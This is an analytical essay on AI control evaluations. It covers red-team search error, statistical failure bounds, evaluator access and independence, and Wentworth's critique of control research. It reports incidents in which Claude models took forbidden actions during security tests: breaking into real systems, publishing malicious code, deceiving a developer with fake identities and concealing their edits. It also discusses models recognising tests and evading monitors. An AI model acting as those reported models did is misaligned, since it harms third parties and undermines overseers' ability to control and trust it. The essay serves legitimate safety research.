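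Shlegeris doesn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI lies in situations where all of this is true. He finds it plausible that the first models capable of causing a catastrophe will be less competent and less consistent.

Evaluators often assume a strong attacker, partly because a protocol that is safe against a strong attacker is also safe against a weak one, which has fewer attack policies to choose from. This inference holds only if the red team has found the strong attacker's best policy.

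Each assumption is also plausible for some future model. A company might train a model on facts about its own software and plans to make it more useful, and published papers might describe the company's safety measures. Shlegeris guesses that a person with an IQ of 140 who knows game theory could often find a nearly ideal strategy within an hour, so a model wouldn't need superhuman ability to do the same. And if developers train against the scheming they can detect, they will tend to remove clumsy schemers and leave competent ones.

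A developer could try to measure these abilities instead of assuming them. But a scheming model might underperform on purpose, so evaluators have to train it on the task to see how well it can do. For some of the abilities on the list, the training would probably teach the model the skill. For example, a neural network can easily learn to act at a precise, very low rate, so training a model to do this would show little about whether it already could. Shlegeris thinks it is easier to measure whether a model can carry out an attack the red team planned for it.

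Fixed assumptions also make a safety score harder to game. If a company could argue that its model is a weak attacker, it might run several doubtful experiments and rely on the most convenient result, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Shlegeris once hoped that regulators could require a standard test with strong assumptions. He is now less enthusiastic because he doubts that companies will have to make such a clear case for safety, and he thinks about half of control research should make these assumptions.

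The threat model limits the attacker in two ways. The red team can study the kind of work the model will do and spend a long time planning, but it doesn't see the specific tasks in the final test. The model also has to produce each attack itself, and evaluators measure how often it succeeds. If they assumed perfect execution as well, almost any protocol that let a model do useful work would fail, and nobody could use the scores to choose between protocols.

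### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long made a similar assumption. In the 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that an encryption system should be secure even if the public knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Redwood Research also quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who heard from a former US National Security Agency official that the agency's designers assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

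The principle lets designers avoid guessing how much the enemy knows, and they can follow it without believing that every enemy knows the system. If a design leaks, they may have to start again, whereas a leaked key is easy to replace. A protocol that is safe only while models don't know about one of its checks has the same weakness as a cipher that relies on a secret design. If a description of the check gets into the training data, every later model may know about it.

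Shlegeris points out that the analogy is imperfect, because developers may be able to control what their AI systems learn much better than the United States could control what reached the Kremlin. The principle is also only about what an attacker knows, so it gives no reason to assume that an attacker can coordinate all its copies or calculate the ideal rate of attack. Cryptographers themselves assume limits on an adversary's computing power. People who use a well-designed public cipher give up very little by assuming that the enemy knows it, whereas a developer who prepares for a very strong schemer may have to give up a lot of useful work.

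### When the strong attacker misleads

Suppose a developer is choosing between two equally useful protocols, and a scheming model could be either strong or weak. The numbers are invented.

| Protocol | Failure rate, strong attacker | Failure rate, weak attacker | Failure rate if nine in ten schemers are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Y | 15% | 1% | 2.4% |

X has the better safety score because evaluators calculate the score from the strong attacker. But if nine in ten schemers are weak, X fails 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5% of the time, and Y fails 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.4% of the time. In that case, a developer who follows the safety score will choose X, even though it fails more than twice as often as Y.

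The argument for conservative assumptions is still correct, since X fails at most 10% of the time against either attacker. It supports an upper limit on each protocol's failure rate, but the protocol with the lower limit may not be safer in practice.

A protocol like Y might rely on a check that works very well unless the attacker understands it. Shlegeris accepts that conservative evaluations undervalue such measures, and thinks some of them achieve a lot for the effort they take. He recommends working mostly under the conservative assumptions, then giving these measures extra credit case by case. This seems reasonable for a careful developer, but a less careful one could give the extra credit to whatever it already wanted to use, which the assumptions were supposed to prevent.

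In the example, Y is better whenever fewer than four in nine schemers are strong, so a developer could choose Y without a precise estimate of that share. However, a strong attacker may do more damage when it succeeds. If its successes are more than 7.2 times as harmful as the weak attacker's, X is better even when nine in ten schemers are weak.

The proportion of strong attackers will probably rise as models improve. Shlegeris considers it plausible that developers will first face schemers with important weaknesses, then schemers for which the conservative assumptions are about right, and eventually schemers far more powerful than that. A developer might therefore start with Y and switch to X. It would need the failure rates for both attackers to plan this, so evaluators should report both. Knowing when to switch would be hard because the abilities that make an attacker strong are difficult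 to measure.

Assuming too strong an attacker can also reduce usefulness. If the strict and light protocols in the earlier trade-off failed only a tenth as often against real schemers as against the assumed attacker, they would tie at a 9% probability of scheming instead of 1%.

Even simulating the strong attacker can take a lot of work. In one project Shlegeris describes, researchers needed a complicated numerical calculation on specialised chips to find the attacker's best rate of attack. He calls it "basically absurd" to suppose an AI could solve this problem in its head. But the researchers had to assume some strategy, and he knew of no alternative that was as principled as the best available strategy or as hard to tune by accident towards a good result.

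### The case against early scheming as the main danger

Some critics doubt that scheming should be the focus. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that even very good control of early AI systems would leave most of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment in place.

Wentworth begins with the scope of control research. Control researchers say their work deals with deliberate subversion by the first very useful AI systems, and doesn't try to solve other kinds of failure or to control much more powerful systems.

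His next premise is that most of the danger comes from those more powerful systems. He pictures two stages, with early systems of roughly human ability followed by superintelligence. He says many researchers put the chance of successful scheming by early systems at 2% to 20%, a range he finds sensible. But he thinks superintelligence will very probably kill or disempower everyone unless somebody first works out how to align it, and that nobody currently knows how.

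Control researchers hope that early AI systems can help with alignment research. Wentworth therefore thinks the most important question about an early system is whether its alignment research is right. He expects it to be wrong for ordinary reasons, and calls the likely output "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. Researchers can't safely test a solution by building a superintelligence, and they will have spent their careers on weaker systems, so they may believe the slop and go ahead with building one.

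The AI doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. A sycophantic model could find clever arguments for its users' favourite ideas. If users ask it to criticise its own proposal, it might reassure them with an argument that has a fatal gap, since it is easier to find an argument that convinces a few people than to solve the problem. Its research could be wrong even if somebody examined the model and correctly concluded that it isn't scheming.

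Wentworth's last premise is that methods for controlling early systems won't carry over to superintelligence, and he notes that control researchers mostly agree. He concludes that control research addresses a small part of the risk and so can't reduce the total much.

This objection is about how much the safety score matters, and it would apply even if the score were perfectly accurate. If the model did everything it was asked and the staff followed every rule, the company could still build a superintelligence based on a mistaken theory.

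One commenter on the post disputed the premise about what early systems have to achieve, arguing that they only need to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. That would make the research less ambitious, but the company would still have to judge whether the successors were trustworthy. Wentworth makes the related point that each generation of AI would have to help align the next one, so a mistake could enter at any step.

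### Shlegeris's reply and the missing debate

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not convinced that control should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks it is robustly good to stop early scheming systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who would ignore such attempts.

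Shlegeris acknowledged that he had not justified a number for how much this matters, because that would require detailed forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided. If so, early scheming would add to the later risk, and Wentworth's two stages would be harder to separate.

Shlegeris also said that control includes getting useful research out of a scheming model. Researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem is technically simpler. A schemer might produce slop deliberately, so learning to get useful research out of it would address part of Wentworth's concern. Shlegeris also supports work on slop that models produce unintentionally, but he doesn't count it as control.

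About eight months later, Wentworth commented that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth thought that Shlegeris had not answered the core of the critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's main belief. He was content to leave the debate there because "not every debate is worth having".

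In the original comments, Shlegeris suggested that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were scheming, and asked whether Wentworth simply thought they wouldn't scheme. Wentworth more or less agreed that they wouldn't, adding that any scheming would be too limited or too incompetent to be the main issue. He based this partly on the AI systems of early 2025, where slop seemed to him a far bigger obstacle than scheming to using them for alignment research.

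A reader of the exchange made up numbers for Wentworth's two stages, with a 10% risk of catastrophe in the early stage and a 99% risk in the later one. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the early risk to 5%, while the same amount spent on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%.

| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
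| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |

The reader concluded that alignment and control were both worth billions, so the two-stage model was not a case against control. But the money spent on alignment improves the chance of survival 18 times as much as the money spent on control, which is roughly Wentworth's point about priorities.

The result depends heavily on the later risk. Each billion dollars in the example roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage. If the later risk were 50% instead of 99%, alignment would add six times as much as control. At 10%, the two would add the same amount. Shlegeris's 20% could be a sensible share or far too much, depending on these assumptions.

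The example also treats the two risks as independent. Another commenter worried that control could prevent small disasters that would have alarmed people, leaving them less prepared for superintelligence. But a developer that catches an AI attempting something terrible could use the evidence to alarm people without a disaster.

### One term in the total risk

The disagreement is easier to locate with a formula for the risk from one deployment:

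Risk of catastrophe = p × S + (1 − p) × N

Let p be the probability that the model is scheming, S the chance of a catastrophe if it is, and N the chance if it isn't. A control evaluation puts an upper limit on S, at least for the kinds of catastrophe its threat model covers. Wentworth thinks N is the larger problem, because an honest model's mistakes could lead a company to build something disastrous.

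Suppose p is 10%, S is 2% and N is 5% (all invented figures). The total is 0.2% + 4.5% = 4.7%. A perfect protocol would reduce S to zero, but the total would fall only to 4.5%. Halving N instead would bring the total to 2.45%. With p at 90%, N at 0.5% and S still at 2%, the first term would be 1.8% and the second 0.05%, so nearly all of the risk would be the kind that a control evaluation measures.

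Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the risk from its models' misalignment in a somewhat similar way. The company argues separately that it expects little harm from known misalignment, that it expects little from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It then judges its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from the first two kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed general misalignment, which is the closest of the three to the attacker in a control evaluation. Control evaluations can help test only the claims about safeguards.

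Evaluators could make the safety score cover slop by counting any run in which staff accept a wrong research result. A red team could deliberately make the same mistakes as an honest model, so the failure rate under the worst attack policy would also be an upper bound on the rate of honest mistakes. But evaluators could count wrong results only on problems whose answers they already knew. Wentworth expects the same AI systems to make real breakthroughs where results are easy to check and to produce slop about alignment, where they aren't. If he is right, a good score on problems with known answers would be weak evidence about the research he is worried about.

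### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides some evidence about how current models cause harm. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

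In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them exposed login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and deleted a user's account.

The other two models lost their targets. An internal research model then broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

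Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning that they would do harm to finish a task, and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between AI agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Besides considering the models' explanations, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

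The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, it said so in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Its stated belief that everything was simulated is therefore a poor excuse for what it did.

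These incidents are evidence about N, the chance of harm from a model that isn't scheming. They also show that a strong simulated attacker can be useful even when no real model is scheming. Suppose evaluators count any unauthorised access to an outside system as a failure. A reckless model's behaviour is then one of the policies the red team could have chosen, so the worst-case failure rate is also an upper bound on the harm from recklessness. A red team trying to reach the internet would probably have found Anthropic's configuration error quickly if evaluators had asked it to test the isolation instead of assuming it worked.

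For the same reason, a developer should be careful about multiplying the failure rate by the probability of scheming. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the failure rate is 3% and the probability of scheming is 1%. The product is a risk of 0.03%. If a non-scheming model causes the same event through recklessness in 1% of runs, the total risk is about 1%, more than 30 times as high.

A red team that imitates a cunning schemer might overlook the failures of a model that is merely careless. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's bad reasoning. Evaluators could therefore include some attack policies based on real incidents, even if an intelligent attacker seems unlikely to choose them.

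### How much the incidents reveal about scheming

The models may conceal their actions in other settings, even though they didn't in these four incidents. In July 2026, UK AISI tested several models with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge.

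AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task, so the behaviour falls short of scheming. But a model that deceives a stranger to finish a task has some of the abilities that control researchers assume an attacker has, and it could use them against its developers if its aims changed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

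More direct tests for scheming have also found little so far. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instances. Together with Anthropic's findings, this suggests that recklessness is currently a more common source of visible harm than scheming, which supports the view that control evaluators assume a kind of attacker that is unusual among today's models. The evidence does little to support Wentworth's account of slop, since the models caused harm through their actions, not through persuasive but mistaken research.

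Four incidents are also too few to show that concealment is rare. If a fifth of all such incidents involved concealment, a random sample of four would still have a 41% chance of including none, and if half did, the chance would be 6%. These four were not a random sample, because they all involved one company's models and tests built by the same outside partner.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe. However, the search started from signs of internet access, so it wouldn't have found a model that quietly sabotaged research without going online. Models that scheme successfully are also the least likely to leave an incident to investigate.

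Some weak signs suggested that Mythos 5's statements didn't match what it internally represented. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity sometimes indicated that it represented the environment as real while it wrote that the environment was simulated. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive. It studied the Opus 4.6 incident in less depth than the others, and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate all four incidents.

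The evidence about later models is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they know they are being tested.

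If training explains the newer models' good behaviour, recklessness may become less of a problem, and scheming could make up a larger share of the remaining risk. If the models are instead recognising the tests, their good behaviour is weaker evidence, and they have gained an ability that a schemer would need. Anthropic warns that more capable models may selectively behave well when they recognise a test, or may get around its monitors. Either way, developers can't assume that the next generation will fail as the models in these incidents did. A developer who chose protocol Y because its current model seemed a weak attacker would have to justify that choice again for each new model.

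## How red-team strength limits the result

A threat model can assume a very strong attacker, but the red team still has to find that attacker's best policy. If the team misses a more damaging attack, the reported score overstates how safe the protocol is under the conditions of the test. Apart from chance variation, a poor search can't make the score too low, because the threat model allows every attack the team finds.

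The same problem affects other AI safety tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on worst-case harm, and concludes that most evaluations underestimate worst-case risks. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company's tests reportedly failed to reveal how sycophantic the model was, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The paper also mentions a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems, and says that established methods cannot provide high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

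### Strong assumptions and weak searches

Conservative assumptions allow the attacker more policies, but they don't help the red team search through them. A team with a protocol's full source code but only two days to attack it might try only the attacks it would have tried without the code.

Three failure rates matter here. The numbers are invented.

| Attack policy | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The worst one the threat model allows | 20% |
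| The worst one the red team found | 4% |
| The one the real model would use | 9% |

The real risk can be higher than the test result, even though the threat model assumes an unrealistically well-informed attacker. Neither the red team nor the real model can exceed 20% under that threat model, but the red team may still do worse than the real model. The real model has less information but may have more skill or more time, and in this example it found a better attack. If the red team had found the 20% policy, a developer could correctly conclude that the real risk was lower than the test result.

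A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. One automated monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks depending on how the researchers generated them, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026).

A weak search can also rank protocols in the wrong order. Suppose protocol X is simple and protocol Y is complicated. The red team understands X well and finds an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, when the best possible attack would succeed 6% of the time. Against Y, it finds an attack that succeeds 3% of the time and misses the best one, which would succeed 12% of the time. Y gets the better safety score because its complexity confused the red team, although its true failure rate is twice as high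 as X's. Comparing the two scores is more reliable than using either one alone only if the red team searched about equally well against both protocols.

### Search error and sampling error

A measured failure rate can differ from the true one because of sampling error or search error. Sampling error is the chance error in an estimate of how often a particular attack policy succeeds. It can make the estimate too high or too low, and it shrinks as evaluators do more runs. Search error is the difference between the true success rate of the worst policy the red team found and that of the worst policy the threat model allows. It always makes the protocol look safer than it is, and repeating the same attack does not reduce it.

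Suppose a red team runs one attack policy 300 times and never causes the unacceptable outcome. If the policy's true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures of the protocol is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true rate p were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that chance less than 5%, so evaluators can give 1% as a 95% upper bound. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

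The bound applies only to the attack policy that the red team ran. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends that readers of safety evaluations ask what the evaluators measured and what claims the measurement supports. Here, the evaluators measured the success rate of one attack, so the result supports a claim about that attack. A claim about the whole protocol also requires an argument that no other permitted attack does much better.

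More runs can make the result look more convincing without showing that the red team found the strongest attack policy. Suppose the red team's policy succeeds 1% of the time, and a policy it missed succeeds 10% of the time. If evaluators see 3 successes in 300 runs, their upper bound is about 2.6%. If they see 300 in 30,000, it is about 1.1%. The larger test measures the red team's policy more precisely, but both bounds are far below the missed policy's 10% success rate.

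Evaluators with a limited number of runs may do better to spread them over several attack policies. If one policy never succeeds in 3,000 runs, they can bound its success rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. If ten policies never succeed in 300 runs each, the bound is 1% but covers all ten. Testing ten policies requires no correction, because any policy with a true success rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of never succeeding in its 300 runs. The second test seems more useful when evaluators are unsure which attack is best, as they usually are.

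The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and an attack that fails on a task once always fails on it, the evaluators have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. Real runs probably fall between full independence and this case, so evaluators should report the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

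Even a true attack success rate of 1% can be far too high if the attacker gets many attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a success rate of at most about 0.01% per attempt, and evaluators would need roughly 30,000 runs without a successful attack to establish this for a single policy.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on how often the developer notices failed ones. Suppose the developer notices 5% of failed attempts and withdraws the model the first time it notices one. An attacker that succeeds on 1% of attempts then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before it loses access. If the developer notices half of failed attempts, the chance is about 2%. A red team should therefore report how often its failed attacks went unnoticed.

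### What would justify trusting a red team

Since more runs can't reveal an attack that nobody tried, evaluators need other evidence that the search was good.

Evaluators could try to show that the red team is at least as good at attacking as the model by planting known weaknesses in copies of the protocol and counting how many the team finds. A team that finds only two out of ten is clearly too weak. Finding all ten is better evidence of skill, but evaluators can plant only the weaknesses they can think of, and the worst attack might exploit one they haven't thought of.

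Evaluators could also give the model the same information as the red team and ask it to devise attacks. If it devises a better one, the red team fell short, and evaluators can add the attack to their results. If it doesn't, the red team may be stronger, or the model may be holding back. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, because models can recognise tests. Such access might help them tell whether the model is holding back. Any comparison would become out of date when the developer released a more capable model.

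Evaluators can roughly estimate how many attacks everyone missed by having several teams work separately and comparing what they find. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds ten distinct attacks and another finds eight, with four in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's attacks. If it also found 40% of all attacks, there are about 20 in total, and the two teams together missed about six.

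This estimate is likely to be too low because both teams will tend to find the easy attacks, and two teams that have read the same papers will think of similar ideas. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how damaging the undiscovered attacks are, but a large number of them is still a good reason to keep searching.

When several red teams reach different failure rates, evaluators should use the highest. If three equally well-tested results are 1%, 2% and 9%, the protocol's failure rate is at least about 9%.

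A red team should also report how many people worked on the attacks, what skills they had, how long they spent, how much computing power they used and which approaches they abandoned. A failure rate of 1% after six months of skilled work is much more reassuring than the same rate after two days. But effort alone is a poor measure of quality, since a team could spend all six months improving one bad idea.

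Finally, evaluators can see whether the results stop changing as the red team works longer. Here is an invented example.

| Hours of red-teaming | Worst failure rate found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 200 | 5% |
| 400 | 5% |

The team found no better attack when it doubled its time from 200 to 400 hours, which is encouraging. If it had stopped at 100 hours, its record would have suggested that more work would find better attacks. But finding nothing new is weak evidence when discoveries are rare. If this team finds a better attack on average once every 1,000 hours, it has an 82% chance of finding none in any given 200 hours.

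The team may also have run out of its own ideas while plenty of others remain. Evaluators could check this by bringing in people who use a different method. If the newcomers soon reach 12%, the earlier results levelled off because of the first team's limits. If both teams level off at about 5%, that seems considerably better evidence than either result alone, though it doesn't rule out an attack that neither method could find.

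### Access to the protocol

A company's own staff know its systems well and can test them for months, but they may hesitate to embarrass colleagues or delay a release. Outsiders have less reason to hesitate, but they often can't test as thoroughly.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. A European Union code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that involves. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers have had days instead of weeks to do their work. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

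Limits on time and access restrict the red team's search for attacks. Suppose a red team can do 200 runs a day and tests each attack policy 300 times. It can test three policies in five days, or 40 policies in 60 days. It might find an attack in 60 days that it would miss in five, so a company that gives its testers less time will tend to get a better safety score. Withholding details of the protocol tends to have the same effect. A reader who doesn't know what access the testers had can't tell whether a good score reflects a safe protocol or a restricted test.

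According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of several AI companies committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators see training, testing and deployment much as employees do. Apollo welcomed this, but cautioned that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

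The promises have had mixed results so far. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of its risk reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

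Good access doesn't guarantee that a red team will search well for attacks, a distinction made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A team could have every employee's permissions and still spend its time on obvious attacks. In a control evaluation, good access mainly rules out the explanation that the failure rate was low because the red team never had a fair chance to do better.

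### Independence

A red team that wants to please a company can stop looking for attacks without falsifying anything. Nobody could tell from the score whether the team had run out of promising ideas or preferred not to find another attack. Independence is therefore especially important when a result depends on how hard the red team searched.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods and access. The letter asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ, which would help readers compare separate searches.

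A company that pays its evaluator can influence it even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the evaluator may want another contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

Even then, the company would still decide whom to let in. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's more detailed independence standard because it can't prevent companies from using future access to pressure evaluators. He imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose both a job offer and his next invitation if his report is anything less than glowing. He also objects that the standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting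 or pending offers.

Stricter disclosure rules could deal with the influence of job offers on evaluators. The pressure to be invited back is harder to address, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason. The company could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing evaluators several years of access in advance, or by letting a government body choose them. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry could weaken the red team, since people who have worked at AI companies may be among the best attackers, and an independent team that finds nothing because it lacks skill is no more useful than a skilled team that stops early.

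### Control over publication

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine this information privately and publish evidence and conclusions. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

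Even a little of this control could distort a safety score. Suppose five teams find worst failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 12%, and the company stops the last team from publishing. The highest published rate falls from 12% to 4%. Suppressing one report is enough because the score depends on the most successful attack. A company with a real secret to protect could remove the details of the attack and still let the team publish its success rate.

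According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix weaknesses before assessors publish them. This is reasonable when a weakness is dangerous, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose a red team finds an attack that succeeds 12% of the time, and the company blocks it. The next-best known attack might succeed 3% of the time, but publishing 3% would be misleading because the team hasn't yet searched for ways around the fix. It would be better to publish the original 12%, then the result of a new search against the changed protocol.

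Keeping the test secret from the developer can help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments for private benchmarks. In a double-blind test, according to the Singapore document, evaluators can't directly access the model's weights, and developers can't find out exactly which tests the evaluators run. Control evaluators could use this method to hide saved attacks from the blue team, so that the attacks stay useful for longer. But they should not hide the protocol from the red team, which has to study it closely.

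Apollo proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about risk are so imprecise. A control evaluation could at least supply a claim precise enough to test, such as that no attack policy within a stated threat model succeeds in more than 5% of runs. An outside team could disprove this by finding one attack that reliably succeeds in 10% of runs. If the team found no such attack, readers would still need to know how hard it had searched.

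## Whether results carry over to real deployments

Even if a red team finds the worst attack policy, it only measures how often that policy succeeds in a test, while a developer wants to know how often it would succeed in deployment. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. A measured failure rate of 3% has external validity if the same attacker would also succeed in about 3% of runs when the developer uses the protocol in real use. For that, the test has to match deployment in its tasks, the outcomes that count as harm, the protocol, the people who respond to warnings, and the model version.

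### Tasks and outcomes

The effect of testing on an unrepresentative set of tasks depends on whether the attacker can wait for a task that is easier to exploit. Suppose a protocol fails against 1% of attacks on short tasks and 8% of attacks on long ones (invented numbers), and that long tasks make up 10% of the test but 60% of the work at the company deploying the model. If each run is a single task, the attacker can't wait for a long one, so the test gives a failure rate of 1.7% while the real rate is 5.2%. Evaluators who know the company's mix of tasks can correct for this by reweighting their results.

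If a run contains 100 tasks and the attacker gets one attempt, the attacker will wait for a long task, so the failure rate will be about 8% with either mix of tasks. But if the evaluators left out long tasks, they would measure 1%, and reweighting couldn't correct this. A protocol looks safer than it is when the evaluation leaves out the kind of task it handles worst, and more dangerous than it is when the evaluation includes a kind it handles badly but the company never uses.

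The definition of harm can also skew results in either direction. Evaluators will overstate the danger if they count damage the company's staff would quickly reverse, and understate it if their runs end before slow damage appears. They may also miss harm they weren't looking for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

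### The protocol and the people who run it

Companies don't always run their safeguards as they describe them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) and revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks as a result. Similarly, the test systems in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents were connected to the internet when they weren't supposed to be.

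Suppose a check catches 95% of attacks but is switched off in 10% of runs. Attacks then get past it 14.5% of the time, almost three times as often as in a test where it is always on. If the attacker can tell when the check is off and waits until then, almost every attack will get past. The safety score can also be too low if the company has safeguards that the evaluators left out, such as its ordinary computer security.

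Reviewers in a test probably know that attacks are coming. They might miss 10% of them, while staff who haven't seen an attack in a year might miss 40% (again, invented numbers). But a company's engineers may spot changes to their own software that hired reviewers would miss.

A company's response to an alarm also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that a company that discovers worrying behaviour might escalate it quickly, or might play it down to focus on other priorities. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers assess whether a critical system keeps working despite human error, a disloyal insider or a broken part. AI companies are seldom assessed as whole organisations in this way. Control evaluators could run a similar test by disabling one check without telling the reviewers and having the red team attack again.

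### New model versions

A failure rate applies to the model that carried out the attacks. A more capable successor will usually attack better, so the old score will overstate the protocol's safety. If the developer also uses the new model to check outputs, it is less clear whether the old score is too high or too low, because attack and defence both improve.

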